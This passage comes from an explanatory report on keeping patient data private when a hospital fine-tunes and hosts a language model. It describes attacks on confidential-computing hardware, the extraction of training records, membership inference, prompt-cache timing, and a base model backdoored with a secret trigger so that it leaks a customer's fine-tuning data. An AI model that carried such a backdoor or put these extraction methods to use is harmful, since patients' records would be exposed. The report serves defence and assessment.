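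The hospital can also test whether its custom model requires storage by setting its account to `none` and sending the model a request. Bedrock is supposed to refuse the request if the model requires storage, so a response should mean that it doesn't. This test works only if Bedrock applies the setting to custom models as it does to others, which AWS needs to confirm.

This could change if Anthropic allowed customers to fine-tune a Fable model. The retention rule can also apply if an application uses a Fable model alongside the custom one. Suppose a developer at the hospital adds a step in which Fable 5.2 checks each draft letter for errors. AWS might still not store the custom model's own traffic, but it would keep the notes and drafts sent to Fable for up to 30 days unless the hospital had an exemption.

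On Foundry and Google's platform, Anthropic's rule also covers only the listed Claude models. A hospital that tuned GPT-4o or Gemini there would have to check Microsoft's or Google's monitoring terms for that model.

### Legal orders to a provider

A court or government can order a provider to hand over data, and what the provider can produce depends on what it has stored and who can decrypt it. Securosis raised this concern about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data a US company controls, even if it is stored in another country. If AWS had stored the hospital's prompts under its own key, it could probably produce a readable copy. If the hospital managed the key in KMS, AWS would still run the key service, though it says it designed its zero-operator-access services to prevent even "coerced disclosure". If the key were on the hospital's own hardware, AWS could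 hand over only encrypted files unless that hardware approved the decryption. The authorities could then send the order to the hospital instead, and disabling the key to block the order might be a crime. Zero data retention protects past prompts better because the provider has no copies to hand over. However, an order could require the provider to start keeping new prompts, which it can read during processing no matter who holds the key.

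## Can weights and prompts be protected while the model is running?

The provider can read the hospital's prompts during processing because a model can't do useful arithmetic on ordinary encrypted data. To draft a letter, the processor turns the patient's notes into numbers and multiplies them by the model's weights. The results would be meaningless if either were still encrypted, so the machine has to decrypt both first.

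Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would avoid this problem, but it is far too slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) reports that it can take up to 10,000 times as long as ordinary computing. At that rate, a letter that a model normally writes in ten seconds would take more than a day.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the practical alternative. The weights are still unencrypted inside the processor, but the hardware isolates the program that uses them and encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it.

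### What the hardware hides

A rented server runs a hypervisor, the program that divides one machine into virtual machines for different customers. Normally the hypervisor, and an engineer who controls it, can read all the virtual machines' memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.

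NVIDIA has added a matching mode to its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU and, on the newer B200 chip, the links between GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues point out that the older H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or its direct links to other GPUs, so a group of H100s has to exchange data through the host processor, which is slow.

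The hospital still has to trust everything inside the virtual machine, including the operating system. If the letter-writing software copied patients' notes to an outside address, the hardware would not stop it.

### From start-up to decrypted weights

Suppose the hospital tunes an open-weight model such as Llama and runs it on a rented machine of this kind. The hardware produces attestations, which are signed reports of what code is running and on what machine, and a key service checks them before it releases the key to the weights:

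1. The hospital builds a software image that contains the serving program but no secrets, and records the image's fingerprint, a short number calculated from its contents. It encrypts the weights separately.
2. The cloud provider starts the image as a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and measures the software that it loads.
3. The GPU starts in its confidential mode and sets up an encrypted link with the virtual machine.
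4. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation. Intel or AMD vouches for the processor's signing key, and NVIDIA for the GPU's.
5. The virtual machine sends both attestations to the key service. The service checks the signatures, compares the fingerprint with the hospital's, and confirms that the firmware is current and debugging is off.
6. If everything matches, the service sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can open. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.
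7. The doctor's program checks an attestation too, and then sends the patient's notes over a TLS connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

An engineer who copied the disk would get only encrypted weights, and an altered image would fail the check in step 5. But if the provider controlled the key service, it could change the rules for releasing the key. A hospital that wants to keep the provider out should therefore run that service itself or have another company run it.

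Step 7 also has a weakness. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led a study of seven ways to tie an attestation to a TLS connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting the connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The doctor's program could check a genuine protected machine and then encrypt the notes for a compromised one. The flaw affects systems already in use, including the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

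### Which services offer it

The hospital has to run the model itself to get this sequence of checks. Under the published instructions for custom models on Bedrock, Foundry, Google's platform and Fireworks AI, customers can choose a key but can't make its release depend on an attestation they have checked. Providers may attest their own machines, as AWS does with Mantle, but a customer who can't check the attestation has to trust the provider.

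Customers who run their own models can rent protected GPUs. In September 2025, Chrapek and colleagues found that only Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s with the confidential mode for production use. Google's version came with a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes 60 gigabytes and leaves some room for prompts, but a much larger model would not fit without compression.

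The hospital could not move its Bedrock model to such a machine, because Bedrock has no way to download a custom model's weights. The same problem rules out tuned versions of Gemini and other models whose developers don't publish the weights. The hospital would have to start from an open-weight model, tune it on a protected machine as well, and take over the updates and repairs that the platform used to handle.

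### What the protection costs

Three teams have run a model with and without TEE protection to measure how much the protection slows it down. Chrapek and colleagues rented confidential and ordinary versions of an Azure machine with one H100. They ran Llama 2 7B on both and varied the prompt length and the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU handles together.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) used a single H100 on Google Cloud. They sent ten requests a second to Mistral-7B and five to the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. Asad and Grunseid tested a machine with eight B200s, keeping the disks and GPUs the same and changing only the protection.

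| Test | Hardware and model | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, September 2025 | One H100, Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | One B200 with stock software, Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | One B200 with modified software, Qwen2.5-72B | Under 1% in most tests |
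| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Four or eight B200s with modified software, MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% on four, about 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% more time |

Wang and colleagues give their losses as 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower, confidential speed. Mistral-7B fell from 1,458.65 tokens a second to 1,239.26, so its loss compared with ordinary running is

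(1,458.65 − 1,239.26) ÷ 1,458.65 ≈ 15%.

Wang and colleagues also found that with the protection on, users waited 22% longer for Mistral-7B's first token and 28% longer for Qwen's. Qwen reached its maximum speed at about 32 simultaneous requests with the protection and about 40 without it. The researchers suggest starting with 15–25% spare capacity and then testing with real traffic.

#### Why the B200 results vary so much

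The arithmetic inside the GPU hardly slows down at all. The delay comes from communication, because the processor has to send the GPU a stream of commands and the confidential mode encrypts each one. Asad and Grunseid measured an extra cost of about 12 microseconds per command. In a test with vLLM, a popular serving program, the processor sent about 185 commands for each step, in which the model adds one token to every answer in the batch. The extra time per step was therefore about

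185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds,

on top of an ordinary step of 4.5 milliseconds. Speed fell from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179, a loss of a third. Software can avoid most of this cost by recording a long series of commands once and replaying it as a single command. In a simplified test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

The 34–39% loss came from a different program, SGLang. It normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. The confidential mode made the GPU wait for each copy. Asad and Grunseid fixed this by moving the copying to a separate worker.

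When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the data they exchange, and better software can't remove the resulting slowdown. They exchange the most data while reading the prompt, so the slowdown is proportionally greater for short answers. On eight B200s, encryption reduced performance by about 14% for answers of 256 tokens but only a few percent for answers of 2,048. Discharge letters are fairly short, so the hospital would do better with a model that fits on one GPU.

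Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company that benefits from low figures. However, they also published the unflattering results and the settings behind each one, so others can repeat the tests. They measured only speed and assumed that the protection works.

It's unclear why Wang and colleagues measured much larger losses than Chrapek and colleagues did on the same kind of GPU. Wang and colleagues did not investigate the cause of their losses, and the two teams used different host processors, models and workloads. The hospital should test its own model and software before it decides how many machines to rent.

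A small hospital might not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama 2 on Intel processors under TDX, which reduced performance by 5–11% in their basic test on one processor. The 7B model produced text faster than people read. For small batches, a confidential GPU could cost up to twice as much per token as the Intel processors.

### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, published in October 2025, that defeats the attestation check. The researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's memory module and its socket, which let them record the encrypted data passing to and from the processor. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts and assembled them with tweezers and a soldering iron.

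The attack works because writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An eavesdropper can't decrypt it, but can recognise a value that has appeared at that address before.

Chuang and colleagues used this to steal a key that Intel's system relies on to sign attestations:

1. They took control of the server's operating system and arranged for the data they wanted to pass through the memory module they were watching.
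2. When the processor signs something, it splits its secret key into small pieces and uses each piece to choose an entry from a table of numbers. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every entry.
3. They watched which encrypted entries the processor then used. Each match revealed one piece of the key, and a single signature was enough to recover it all.

Anyone with the stolen key could sign false attestations on any computer, including one with no protection. The key came from a fully updated machine, so a check for old firmware would not have caught the false attestations.

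They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a language model chat program outside any TEE, but its users would still have seen valid attestations for both the processor and the GPU. If an attacker did this to the hospital, the hospital's key service would release the key in step 6, and the attacker could read the weights and every prompt.

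#### Does the attacker need to reach the hospital's server?

The attacker needs physical access to a server, but not necessarily the one that runs the hospital's model. Someone could buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key to sign false attestations. They would still need to obtain the encrypted weights and get the hospital's key service to communicate with their machine. An employee of the provider could do that more easily than a stranger.

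The hospital can make this harder by accepting only processors that it knows are in a guarded data centre. Chuang and colleagues recommend keeping a list of such processors or checking the machine's location, and both methods were coming into use. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that a known organisation vouch for each machine. All these methods make the hospital partly dependent on the provider again, because it has to trust someone's statement about where the processor is.

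#### Why there is no patch

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so a fix needs new hardware. It also involves a trade-off between security and the amount of memory protected. An earlier version of Intel's technology, for personal computers, prevented this attack by varying the encryption with every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up that feature so that servers could protect up to a terabyte.

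Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research "does not change" the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and rules out a mitigation.

Customers could easily have expected more protection from TDX, since Intel's Kodalapura lists defence against simple physical attacks, such as memory probing, among its objectives. The encryption does stop someone who taps the memory from reading it directly. But TEE.fail also starts by tapping the memory, using equipment that hobbyists can afford.

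### The attacks of 2026

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, describes an interposer that interferes with it. The parts cost $159, and the researchers have released the designs.

DDRop exploits the lack of freshness checks. The processor can decrypt data in memory but can't tell whether it is the latest version. The device makes the memory module ignore a write, so the old data stays in place and the processor later reads it as if it were new.

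On Intel TDX, the researchers dropped the writes that set up a new page table, which determines the parts of memory that a virtual machine can reach. The table kept old entries that the researchers had planted, and these gave their own virtual machine access to any address in the server's memory. They used this access in two ways:

- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success at each attempt. They could then copy its memory in plain form and restore the original settings, so its owner would notice nothing. In the hospital's case, the copy could include the key to the weights and the notes of current patients.
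- They started a virtual machine of their own with a back door, and replaced its recorded fingerprint with that of trusted software. It then passed attestation.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the attack could read a victim's memory and switch on debug mode only in TDX's default mode. The false fingerprint also worked in TDX's stronger, optional mode, so attestation would still be a problem for customers who chose it.

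The attacker must already control the server's software but needs only one short visit to install the device. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician or someone handling the server during delivery might install it. They also mention access under a legal order, so a government that could not get the hospital's prompts from storage might get them from memory.

#### Attacks without a device

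A guarded building doesn't protect against attacks that need only software. Several appeared in 2026, mostly against AMD.

In September, *Mior* (2026) showed how a malicious hypervisor could defeat SEV-SNP. When an AMD server starts, a security chip fills in a table that records which virtual machine owns each part of memory. The attack redirects the chip's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The chip's checks succeed, but the real table stays empty, and the hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge attestations. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) had earlier used a related method to make the same chip write values chosen by the attacker.

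Other attacks target the secrets inside the processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret that one generation of AMD's server processors uses to derive its attestation keys. A firmware update may not restore trust in a processor whose secret has been extracted. *SKYFALL* recovered parts of a protected virtual machine's state from data left in a processor's cache, its small, fast working memory.

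Comparable work on Intel found less severe problems. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a study in which a malicious host inferred sensitive data from the timing and pattern of memory use. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its software guidance, which leaves the job to whoever wrote the hospital's serving program. Google's review of TDX 1.5 did not examine leaks of this kind. These leaks can matter for models because a 2024 attack called HyperTheft extracted weights from patterns in encrypted memory, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

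### Neighbours, intruders and the machine's owner

A TEE is a good defence against other tenants. If a neighbour broke out of their own virtual machine and took over the host, the hospital's memory would still be encrypted, and they would need a second attack, such as *Mior*, to read it. Renting a whole GPU also helps. *GPUBreach* (2026) showed that a program could corrupt an NVIDIA GPU's memory and take control of the GPU, then its host, although the full attack worked on only one GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode did not allow customers to split an H100 when Chrapek and colleagues tested it, so the hospital would have had no neighbours on its GPU.

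A TEE would reduce the damage from a remote intruder with stolen credentials only if the intruder used an administrator's account to reach the host or copy the disk. The protected machine would still answer the intruder's prompts. A hospital worried mainly about stolen passwords should spend on permissions and monitoring first.

Protection from the machine's owner is the main reason to buy a TEE, but the evidence for it is the most mixed. TEE.fail and DDRop require both physical access to the server and control of its hypervisor. At a large cloud company, the technicians who have physical access may be different people from the engineers who control the hypervisor, so neither could carry out the attack alone on the company's servers. An engineer could still try a software attack, so the hospital's key service should reject machines with outdated firmware.

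The company as a whole has both kinds of access, and so does the owner of a small GPU hosting business. Chuang and colleagues found the widest gap in networks that let anyone contribute a server from anywhere, because users there rely on attestation instead of trusting the operator. A cheap host with a valid attestation may therefore be a worse choice than an established cloud without attestation.

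If the hospital can't accept any risk that the owner will read its patients' notes, it should own the machine. The letter-writing model could fit on one H100, which Chrapek and colleagues priced at about $30,000 in 2025. The hospital would then have to guard the server room itself.

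## What can a permitted user extract from the model?

A doctor with permission to use the hospital's model can send it any prompt, including one designed to extract another patient's details. Encryption, private connections and protected hardware don't prevent this, because the details appear in an answer the doctor is allowed to read. AWS warns that fine-tuned models "can replay some of the fine tuning data". Bedrock doesn't keep the training letters after the job finishes, but the custom model's weights may retain parts of them.

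### Why a model remembers some details better than others

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce details that it could not have worked out from a general knowledge of language. It memorises one token at a time. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training then pushes up the score of the token that actually came next. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) explains that this push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token.

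Suppose one of the hospital's letters reads "Mrs Abernethy went home in good condition after treatment for porphyria", a rare disease. After "in good", the model might give "condition" a probability of 0.95, so the push is 0.05. After "Mrs", it might give "Abernethy" a probability of 0.001, so the push is 0.999. The unusual words in a letter therefore change the model most, and these are often the words that identify the patient.

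Text that is repeated in the training data has more influence on the model. If Mrs Abernethy has been in hospital eight times and the letter from each stay repeats her medical history, the model trains on that history eight times in every pass through the data. Doctors often copy text from one note to the next, so patients with long records are likely to be more exposed to extraction.

### What researchers recovered from models trained on patient records

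Three teams trained models on real medical records and then tried to extract those records from the models. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) used notes from family doctors across the United States. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health System. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) used discharge letters from a hospital in Munich.

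| Team | Model and method | Training data | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronaghi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, continued pre-training | 378,035 notes on 26,948 patients | Name, date of birth, and the date, doctor and place of the last appointment | 95.9% of answers copied at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's notes |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned to suggest diagnoses | 10,000 inpatient records | The beginning of a record | 10,000 answers reproduced 3,192 dates, ages, names and places from the records |
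| Szep and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned with an adapter | Discharge letters, from a set of 26,306 | The 50 tokens before a name | Fewer than one correct name per model, on average |

The American result is the most worrying because the attacker needed only the details in an appointment reminder, which a relative or a billing clerk might see, and one answer from the model per patient. The model also revealed diagnoses, scoring 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were much lower for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so age and sex alone do not explain the results. An attacker who knew only public facts, such as a patient's job and number of children, did little better than chance.

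However, those scores count only the answers that mentioned the condition. Across all the attacks tested, about a third of answers mentioned it for abortion, and about a third for HIV. Nearly half the patients used to test the HIV attacks had HIV, compared with fewer than 1% in the training notes, so false alarms would be a bigger problem for someone searching a whole practice. Copied text is also not always private, because 36% of the copied tokens came from standard phrases such as "Negative for chest pain".

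At Yale, the attacker's success depended on already having much of the record. The share of answers with a copied 30-token passage rose from 2.3% when the prompt contained 50 tokens of the record to 28.2% when it contained 500. In a related medical model, Li and colleagues also found that memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A hospital that stops training when accuracy peaks will therefore have a model that has already memorised some records.

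In the Munich study, fine-tuning hardly helped the attacker. When Szep and colleagues also supplied each name's initial, the tuned models produced 14 different correct names on average, while the original model, which had not been trained on the letters, produced 15. The number of times a name appeared in the training data explained only 24% of the variation in how often the models produced it. Names in letterheads were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger.

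This may still fit the idea that repeated details are the most exposed, because the Munich model was trained to write follow-up plans in which the researchers had masked the names. Patients' names appeared only in its input, so it never had to produce them. The American model was trained to predict every word of every note. The hospital's project falls between the two because it would use fine-tuning, as in Munich, but would train its model to write whole letters, which contain diagnoses and treatments.

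### Testing whether a letter was in the training data

Membership inference is a test of whether a given record was in a model's training set. The basic score is the model's loss on the record, which measures how badly the model predicts it. For a letter x of T tokens, where pₜ is the probability the model gives to token t after reading the tokens before it,

L(x) = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T).

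A low loss on a letter suggests that the model was trained on it. But a routine letter has a low loss in any model, so attackers get better results by comparing the tuned model with its base model. Suppose the tuned model gives every token in a letter a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, and the base model gives every token 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. The gap of 0.92 suggests that the letter was in the fine-tuning data. A routine letter that both models predict equally well has a gap of zero.

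Ilić and colleagues improved the test by looking only at tokens the tuned model still gets wrong, where training leaves the clearest trace. At those positions, they add up all the increases in log-probability since fine-tuning (P) and all the decreases (N), and use P ÷ N as the score. They tried it on models fine-tuned on 10,000 passages of news text, with the threshold set so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of passages from outside the training set:

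| Model | Training passages detected after full fine-tuning | Training passages detected after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Training a small adapter instead of all the weights therefore gave substantial protection, although the researchers tried only one LoRA setting and the protection was weaker in the larger model. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 letters, ten of which were in the training set. Against the Llama adapter, the test would correctly flag about two and wrongly flag about ten. Against the fully tuned model, it would correctly flag all ten and wrongly flag about ten others.

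The attacker needs the exact text of the letter, so a positive result may add little to what they already know. It matters more if every training letter came from an HIV clinic, because membership would then reveal the diagnosis. Attackers can also use the test to separate genuine training text from text the model invented.

This version of the test requires access to the base model and to the tuned model's token probabilities. The hospital can make the test harder by returning only finished letters. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method for attackers who cannot see inside the model. The attacker adds carefully chosen text to the prompt and estimates how much better the model could still learn to predict the candidate record. If the record was in the training set, the estimated improvement is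 small because the model has already learned to predict it.

### A base model designed to leak

A dishonest developer can prepare a base model so that it later gives up a customer's fine-tuning data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, using Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters:

1. Before publishing the model, the developer trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a query from its training data that starts with a particular word.
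2. A customer downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private examples. The model still obeys the secret instruction, but now repeats the customer's queries.
3. The developer sends the instruction to the customer's finished model as an ordinary user and collects the answers.

In the best realistic test, the attack recovered 76.3% of 5,000 queries word for word. This rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew which words the queries started with and how many queries began with each. The tampered models did as well as normal ones on general tests, so a customer would have no reason to suspect them.

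The "queries" in the hospital's training set are patients' clinical notes. Before using the model, customers can test it by asking it to repeat its training data, but Zhang and colleagues defeated that test by using nonsense words as the secret instruction. Longer training made the leak worse.

The attack relies on a common default setting that trains the model to predict the queries as well as the answers. Training the hospital's model to predict only the letters should remove the basis for this particular attack, though the letters themselves could still leak. The hospital should also download base models only from developers it trusts and check that the account publishing them is genuine. The researchers demonstrated the attack on public datasets and report no real case.

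### Removing records and duplicates

The most direct defence is to filter out confidential data before training, which AWS advises customers to do. A customer who has trained on confidential data by mistake should delete the model, filter the data and train again.

Automatic filters miss some sensitive details. Li and colleagues checked 200 of their model's answers by hand and found 30 identifying details that a leading detection tool had missed, mostly patients' sex. They found another 98 sensitive details that standard definitions of identifying information don't cover, such as alcohol abuse, family relationships and unusual treatments. A rare diagnosis can identify a patient even in a letter without a name, for example if only one person in a small town has porphyria.

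The hospital could replace each name, date and address with a placeholder, train on the result, and have the letter-writing program insert the real details afterwards. This would do little harm to the letters, because the model can learn the house style without Mrs Abernethy's name. Removing mentions of rare diseases would do more harm, because the model would then write worse letters about them.

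Removing duplicates also takes little effort, but exact matching is not enough. The same history may appear in eight letters that differ elsewhere, so the hospital needs to look for repeated paragraphs as well as repeated files. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the copied passages that were revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. The Munich results suggest that removing these repeats will help less if the model never has to produce the passage.

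### Separate adapters for groups with different access

If a hospital's surgery and psychiatry departments share a model fine-tuned on patient records, a surgeon might extract psychiatric details from it, because the model can't apply the records system's access limits. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) call this kind of leak a critical security risk of fine-tuning.

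Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) propose a solution in *Permissioned LLMs*. The hospital would train one adapter on psychiatric letters and another on surgical letters, and leave the base model unchanged. When a surgeon sends a request, the surrounding system checks who sent it and switches on only the surgical adapter. The answer cannot draw on psychiatric letters, because none of the weights in use were trained on them. This guarantee depends on the system identifying the user correctly.

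Some doctors need access to several departments' data. The researchers tried three ways to provide it:

- **Run several adapters together and average their effects.** Quality collapsed with more than two.
- **Merge the adapters into one.** This worked better, but quality fell as the number of adapters grew.
- **Train an adapter for each combination of departments.** This gave the best results but needed the most training. Ten departments have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations, although a real hospital would use only a few of them.

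Separate adapters need little extra storage. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a similar system in which each request must include a key to unlock an adapter. Two adapters and the component that checks the key added 0.79–1.34% to the size of the model. The larger drawback is that each adapter learns from fewer letters. *DOMBA* (2024) found that training a separate model for each access level could substantially reduce quality for this reason.

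Separate adapters also make deletion easier. If the hospital had to remove a psychiatric patient's letter, it could retrain only the psychiatric adapter. On Bedrock, a separate custom model for each department would have the same benefit.

Other methods try to control what a single shared model reveals. Customers can instruct it to withhold certain information, but users can often get around such instructions with their prompts. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes adjusting the model's internal calculations according to the user's permissions, without further training. But the restricted knowledge is still in the weights, so the hospital would be relying on the adjustment to work for every prompt. Jayaraman and colleagues argue that access control should be absolute, which favours leaving the knowledge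 out of the model.

None of these methods separates patients within a department. A surgeon could still try to extract details about a colleague's surgical patient.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record, M the training method, and S any set of possible results. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

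Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. δ is a small extra allowance, such as 0.00001.

Suppose that without Mrs Abernethy's letter, there is a 1% chance that training produces a model that links her to porphyria. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so adding her letter can raise the chance to at most

2.718 × 1% + 0.001% ≈ 2.7%.

With ε = 6, e^ε is about 403, which puts the limit above 100%, so the formula guarantees nothing in this example. The guarantee covers anything people later do with the model, so an attacker can't weaken it by sending more prompts.

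At each training step, the usual method, DP-SGD, calculates how each letter would alter the weights, scales down any change above a fixed limit, adds the changes together and mixes in random noise. A single unusual letter then has little influence, but the noise also hides some of what the hospital wants the model to learn.

The cost varies enormously between tasks:

| Test | ε | Task score without privacy | Task score with privacy | Effect on leakage |
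|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szep and colleagues, follow-up plans from discharge letters | 6 | 0.719 | 0.701 | Names produced from anywhere in the data fell from 1,562 to 327 |
| Szep and colleagues, facts from pathology reports | 6 | 0.862 | 0.551 | Names fell from 11 to 9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, maths problems with a tampered model | 4 | 14.0% | 1.2% | Average overlap with real queries fell from 50.9% to 0.9% |
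| Zhang and colleagues, maths problems with a tampered model | 100 | 14.0% | 4.6% | Average overlap with real queries fell from 50.9% to 1.3% |

The amount of data may explain part of the difference. The Munich team had 26,306 discharge letters but only 2,553 pathology reports, and the maths test used 5,000 examples. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that DP-SGD needs large datasets and very large batches to help the useful signal stand out from the noise. A hospital with tens of thousands of letters might therefore lose little quality, while a small clinic could end up with a useless model. Dong (2026), who proposes an improved method in *DP-SelFT*, says the quality gap remains substantial even with LoRA.

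Differential privacy normally protects individual records, not patients or facts. If Mrs Abernethy has ten letters, each with ε = 1, the limit for all ten together is much weaker, and the factor could reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's letters as one record, which requires more noise. Even then, a fact about her could leak from her sister's letters.

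Szep and colleagues also trained a finished model to prefer text with the names masked. In an 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the number of names it produced that appeared anywhere in the data from 5,469 to 18, compared with 1,177 under differential privacy. The task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. These results came from a single training run. The method offers no mathematical guarantee, but a hospital could add it after ordinary fine-tuning.

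### Copying the model and imitating it

A permitted user of the hospital's model receives only text. They can therefore imitate the model by training a different one on its answers, which is called distillation, much more easily than they can copy it, which requires taking its weights.

Prompts can still reveal some facts about a model's design. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used response times to find evidence of the unpublished general design of an OpenAI model that converts text into numbers for searching. But knowing a model's design does not give a user its billions of weights.

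A user may need few prompts to imitate the model. Microsoft advises that hundreds or thousands of examples are enough for successful fine-tuning, and this applies to imitators too. A user who saved 1,000 sets of notes, along with the letters the model wrote from them, could fine-tune an open-weight model on those pairs. The imitation would probably pick up the house style but handle cases missing from the examples less well.

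Zhang and colleagues point out that realistic queries are harder to obtain than answers. An attacker who extracted the hospital's training notes could send them back to the model and collect a matching letter for each one. A leak of training data can therefore also help someone imitate the model.

### What rate limits and monitoring can stop

Rate limits work best against attacks that need many requests. Suppose the hospital limits each user to 500 letters a day, which is generous for a doctor. The table shows how long different attacks would take:

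| Aim | Requests | Time at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about one patient | 1 | Immediate |
| Collect 1,000 letters for an imitation | 1,000 | 2 days |
| Recover 41% of 5,000 queries from a tampered 7-billion-parameter model | 15,000 | 30 days |
| Recover 95% from a tampered 32-billion-parameter model, under ideal conditions | 1,000,000 | About 5½ years |

The last two rows use the sample counts from Zhang and colleagues' experiments. An attacker with several accounts could go faster, so the hospital also needs a limit for the whole model.

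Monitoring can catch some of what rate limits miss. A prompt that contains a patient's name and appointment details but no clinical notes is suspicious, because the model can't write a proper letter from it. The hospital could prevent such prompts by having the letter-writing program build every prompt from the records system, and only for the doctor's own patients. Doctors would not be able to type prompts themselves.

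The program could also check each draft for long passages that match a training letter but don't appear in the current patient's notes. It would have to ignore standard phrases to avoid blocking many harmless letters, and it would miss a diagnosis that the model had reworded. Imitation is harder to spot because the user sends normal notes and gets normal letters, so an unusual number of requests may be the only sign.

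### What a shared prompt cache reveals

A user can also learn about other people's prompts without seeing any of their text. Many services keep the calculations for recent prompts in a cache and reuse them when a new prompt starts the same way, so the answer begins sooner. If users share a cache, someone can send a guess such as "Discharge notes for Mrs Abernethy, porphyria" and time the response. A fast answer suggests that another user recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Gu and colleagues found caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. The attacker has to guess the wording exactly, which is easier when a program starts every prompt with the same template. The hospital should ask its provider whether other customers share its cache. It can also protect patients from curious colleagues by starting each prompt with a random code for each doctor, so that one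 doctor's guess never matches another doctor's prompt. This would slow answers, because doctors could no longer share the calculations for the template.
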